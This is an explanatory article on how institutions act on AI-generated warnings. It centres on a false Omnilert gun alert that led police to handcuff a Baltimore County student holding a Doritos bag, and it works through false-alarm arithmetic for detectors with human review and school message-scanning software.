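Members of Congress have proposed giving the government more power to act on warnings about AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, lists three major proposals to regulate frontier AI as of 4 December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

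Federal officials with the power to block a model would have authority that California's office lacks, but they could still receive a warning and decide not to use that power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. If officials did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, whereas under SB 53 a company can carry on while officials read its report. An understaffed regulator could then delay safe and useful models for months, so Congress would have to give it enough experts to reach a decision as well as the power to refuse approval.

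## A false gun alert at a Baltimore County school

An alert can do harm when people act on it too readily. On the evening of 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system that searches school camera footage for guns had flagged him while he was holding a bag of Doritos. School and police staff had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

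### How a cancelled alert led to a police search

Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes the system. The school district introduced it in 2023, and by spring 2024 it covered every school, using more than 7,000 existing cameras. When the software finds something that looks like a gun, Omnilert's staff check the image before the district gets it, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). A lawsuit says the software put the probability of a gun at 90% in Allen's case. Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its reviewers forwarded the image within seconds because it closely resembled a gun.

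Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal, Kate Smith, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

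Allen was waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice when officers made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. He told a local television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die, according to Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The lawsuit alleges that officers also handcuffed and searched three of his friends. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage in which several officers looked at the picture from the alert and concluded that it looked more like a bag.

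Omnilert said that its process had "functioned as intended". The district's superintendent said much the same, and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Each may have been right about its own part. The software flagged an image for people to check, and the district's reviewers rejected it within two minutes. The police responded to a report of an armed person, but the reviewers had already dismissed it.

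Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the alert and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, whereas Omnilert had blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way he held it. The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not settle the question, because software that does not consider race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which cannot be answered by examining the software.

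### Who had to act and who could stop the response

| Who | Duty | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers | Check images the software had flagged | Discard an image or forward it |
| District safety office | Assess the alert, and tell the police if it was valid | Cancel the alert |
| Principal | None under the alert procedure | Contact the safety office or the school resource officer |
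| School resource officer | Follow the after-hours procedure | Ask whether the alert was still active |
| Responding officers | Answer the report | Choose how to approach the students, and end the search |

The district sent alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes". Smith therefore had discretion, but she probably did not feel free to ignore a picture of an apparent gun at her own school. A spokesperson first said that Smith had followed protocol, and later said that administrators should work directly with the central security office. The inspector general could not confirm that administrators had been trained before the system went live, because the district provided no attendance logs.

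The safety office had authority to cancel the alert, but cancelling it in Omnilert could not stop a phone call the office did not know about. Someone who knew about both the cancellation and the phone call could have called the precinct in the six minutes before the police arrived. The police representative who had helped cancel the alert was well placed to do so, but apparently did not know that Smith had reported it again.

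Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. In the experiments on diffusion of responsibility, adding recipients made each one less likely to respond but could still raise the chance that somebody would. That helps in a real emergency but does harm when the alert is false. If each of the 15 recipients independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of missing a cancellation and setting off a police response, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%.

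### Why a cancellation needs its own delivery

People who had already seen the picture had to receive and read a second alert, the cancellation, and stop any response they had started. Smith opened the original alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. Smith noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

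The lawsuit alleges that Smith had not acknowledged the cancellation. If so, the safety office had 11 minutes to notice this and telephone her before she called the officer. As far as the district's and inspector general's accounts show, no rule required the office to do so.

Hawaii had a similar problem in January 2018, when officials mistakenly warned the public of an incoming missile. They cancelled the alert at 8:12 a.m., which stopped further broadcasts and text messages. But people who had already received the warning got no official message that it was false until 8:45, according to Civil Beat (2018).

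A school system could mark the original picture as cancelled, so anyone who opened the old link would see the new status. It could also ask each recipient to confirm reading the cancellation, and have someone phone those who don't. A recipient might already have called the police, so the cancellation has to reach the police too. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. The check would work only if the dispatcher knew that the report came from an AI alert, and the words "suspicious person with a weapon" could equally describe something a witness had seen.

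Asking 15 people to confirm every cancellation would create many extra messages and could cause alert fatigue. Sending the first alert to fewer people would avoid much of this. In Charles County, Maryland, where schools also use Omnilert, only the security team receives alerts. Its director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He also described students flagged with toy weapons, so he may have been counting differently from Baltimore County. Baltimore County is also a much larger district.

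The district's first response relied mainly on people remembering the rules. It promised annual reminders about the alerts, told administrators to take concerns to the safety office, and said police would remind school resource officers of after-hours procedures. After the inspector general's report, it agreed to adopt recommendations that went further, including reviewing how many people receive alerts and switching from text messages to Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

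### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations are dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real. If 1,000 of the conversations were dangerous, the same detector would produce 900 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half would be real.

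If every alert in the first case required a call to the police, officers would go to about 1,000 harmless people and nine of the ten dangerous ones.

Human review changes these numbers considerably. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the dangerous conversations they see and wrongly passes on 5% of the harmless ones. A second, equally accurate reviewer then independently checks whatever the first passed on.

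| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | False alerts for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| After one review | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 6 |
| After two reviews | 7.3 | 2.5 | 74% | 0.3 |

Each review also discards some real dangers. After two reviews, the company misses an average of 2.7 of the 10 dangerous conversations, compared with one when it relied on software alone. The calculation probably overstates how much the second reviewer helps, since that person may be misled by the same details as the first or try less hard because somebody has already checked.

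If each review takes ten minutes, the first round takes about 168 hours. If the million conversations are one day's traffic and a reviewer can read alerts for six hours a day, the company needs 28 reviewers on duty every day, or about 39 employees working five days a week. The second round adds only about ten hours because few alerts are left. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need about 3,900 people for the first round. A short deadline would raise the number further, since the company would need enough reviewers for its busiest hours.

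Baltimore County's figures follow a similar pattern. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required it to notify the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, then, about 400 went to the district, and it had to notify the police about fewer than four. The district budgeted $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, or about $5 per student.

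In their lawsuit, the students cite the 1% figure as proof that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects worth checking, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. The district received thousands of alerts in those two years. If each had required a call to the police, more than 99% of the resulting visits would still have been unnecessary.

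### Software that reads students' messages

Many schools also use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such services. Twelve monitored students around the clock, so an alert could arrive when no teacher or counsellor was at work to assess it. Only six had their own staff to review what the software flagged.

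Gaggle, one of these companies, sent a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, the Associated Press reported in August 2025. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. That false-alarm rate is far lower than in the million-conversation example, partly because self-harm and bullying are much more common than planned attacks. Staff still looked into the private writing of hundreds of students for no good reason.

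In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made about killing people in an online chat with classmates. She spent a night in a cell. State law required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, so a teacher who knew the girl had little chance to work out what she had meant. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

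The benefits are harder to measure. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, and others may have been traumatised by a hospitalisation they did not need. Educators told the Associated Press that the software had saved lives. In Baltimore County, councilman Julian Jones said that the district and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement does not describe any.

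### A duty to assess before a duty to intervene

How certain somebody should be before responding depends on the consequences of a mistake. Reading an alert takes a few minutes, so it can be worthwhile even if fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real. Sending armed officers to a group of teenagers could get one of them killed. A trained person should therefore have to assess every alert within a set time, and a duty to intervene should begin only if that person finds a credible danger.

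Baltimore County already had most of this. Its safety staff had to assess each alert and notify the police if they validated it, and at Kenwood they assessed the alert correctly in two minutes. A rule for gun alerts also has to cover what happens if nobody responds. The alert could pass to a second assessor after a minute, and then to the police with a clear statement that no one at the district had confirmed it.

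Intervention can also start with something milder than an armed response. Stoddard says he can usually send a principal a picture of the flagged students, ask who they are and contact their parents. At Kenwood, a call to the football coach might have been enough to find out what Allen was holding. If a reviewer could plainly see a gun, these steps would be too slow and the police should come at once.

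The Lawyers' Committee also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule would probably have prevented the search, because Smith relied on the same image that the reviewers had rejected. But the rule should not apply to new evidence. A principal who sees a student with a gun must be able to call the police immediately, whatever the safety office decided about an earlier image.

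Some false alarms will get through even if everyone follows the procedure. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Students moved to another area while officers searched the school, and no weapon was found, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. If reviewers had looked at the image and could not rule out a gun, a search was a reasonable response.

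A duty to assess alerts doesn't help when the software misses a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. A student injured in the attack is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the handgun. More sensitive software might catch more guns, but it would also produce more false alerts for people to assess.

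Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Besides damages, they want a court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills that would require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools, according to Education Week (2026). A state that makes schools install detectors would also have to make sure the schools had enough trained people to assess the alerts.
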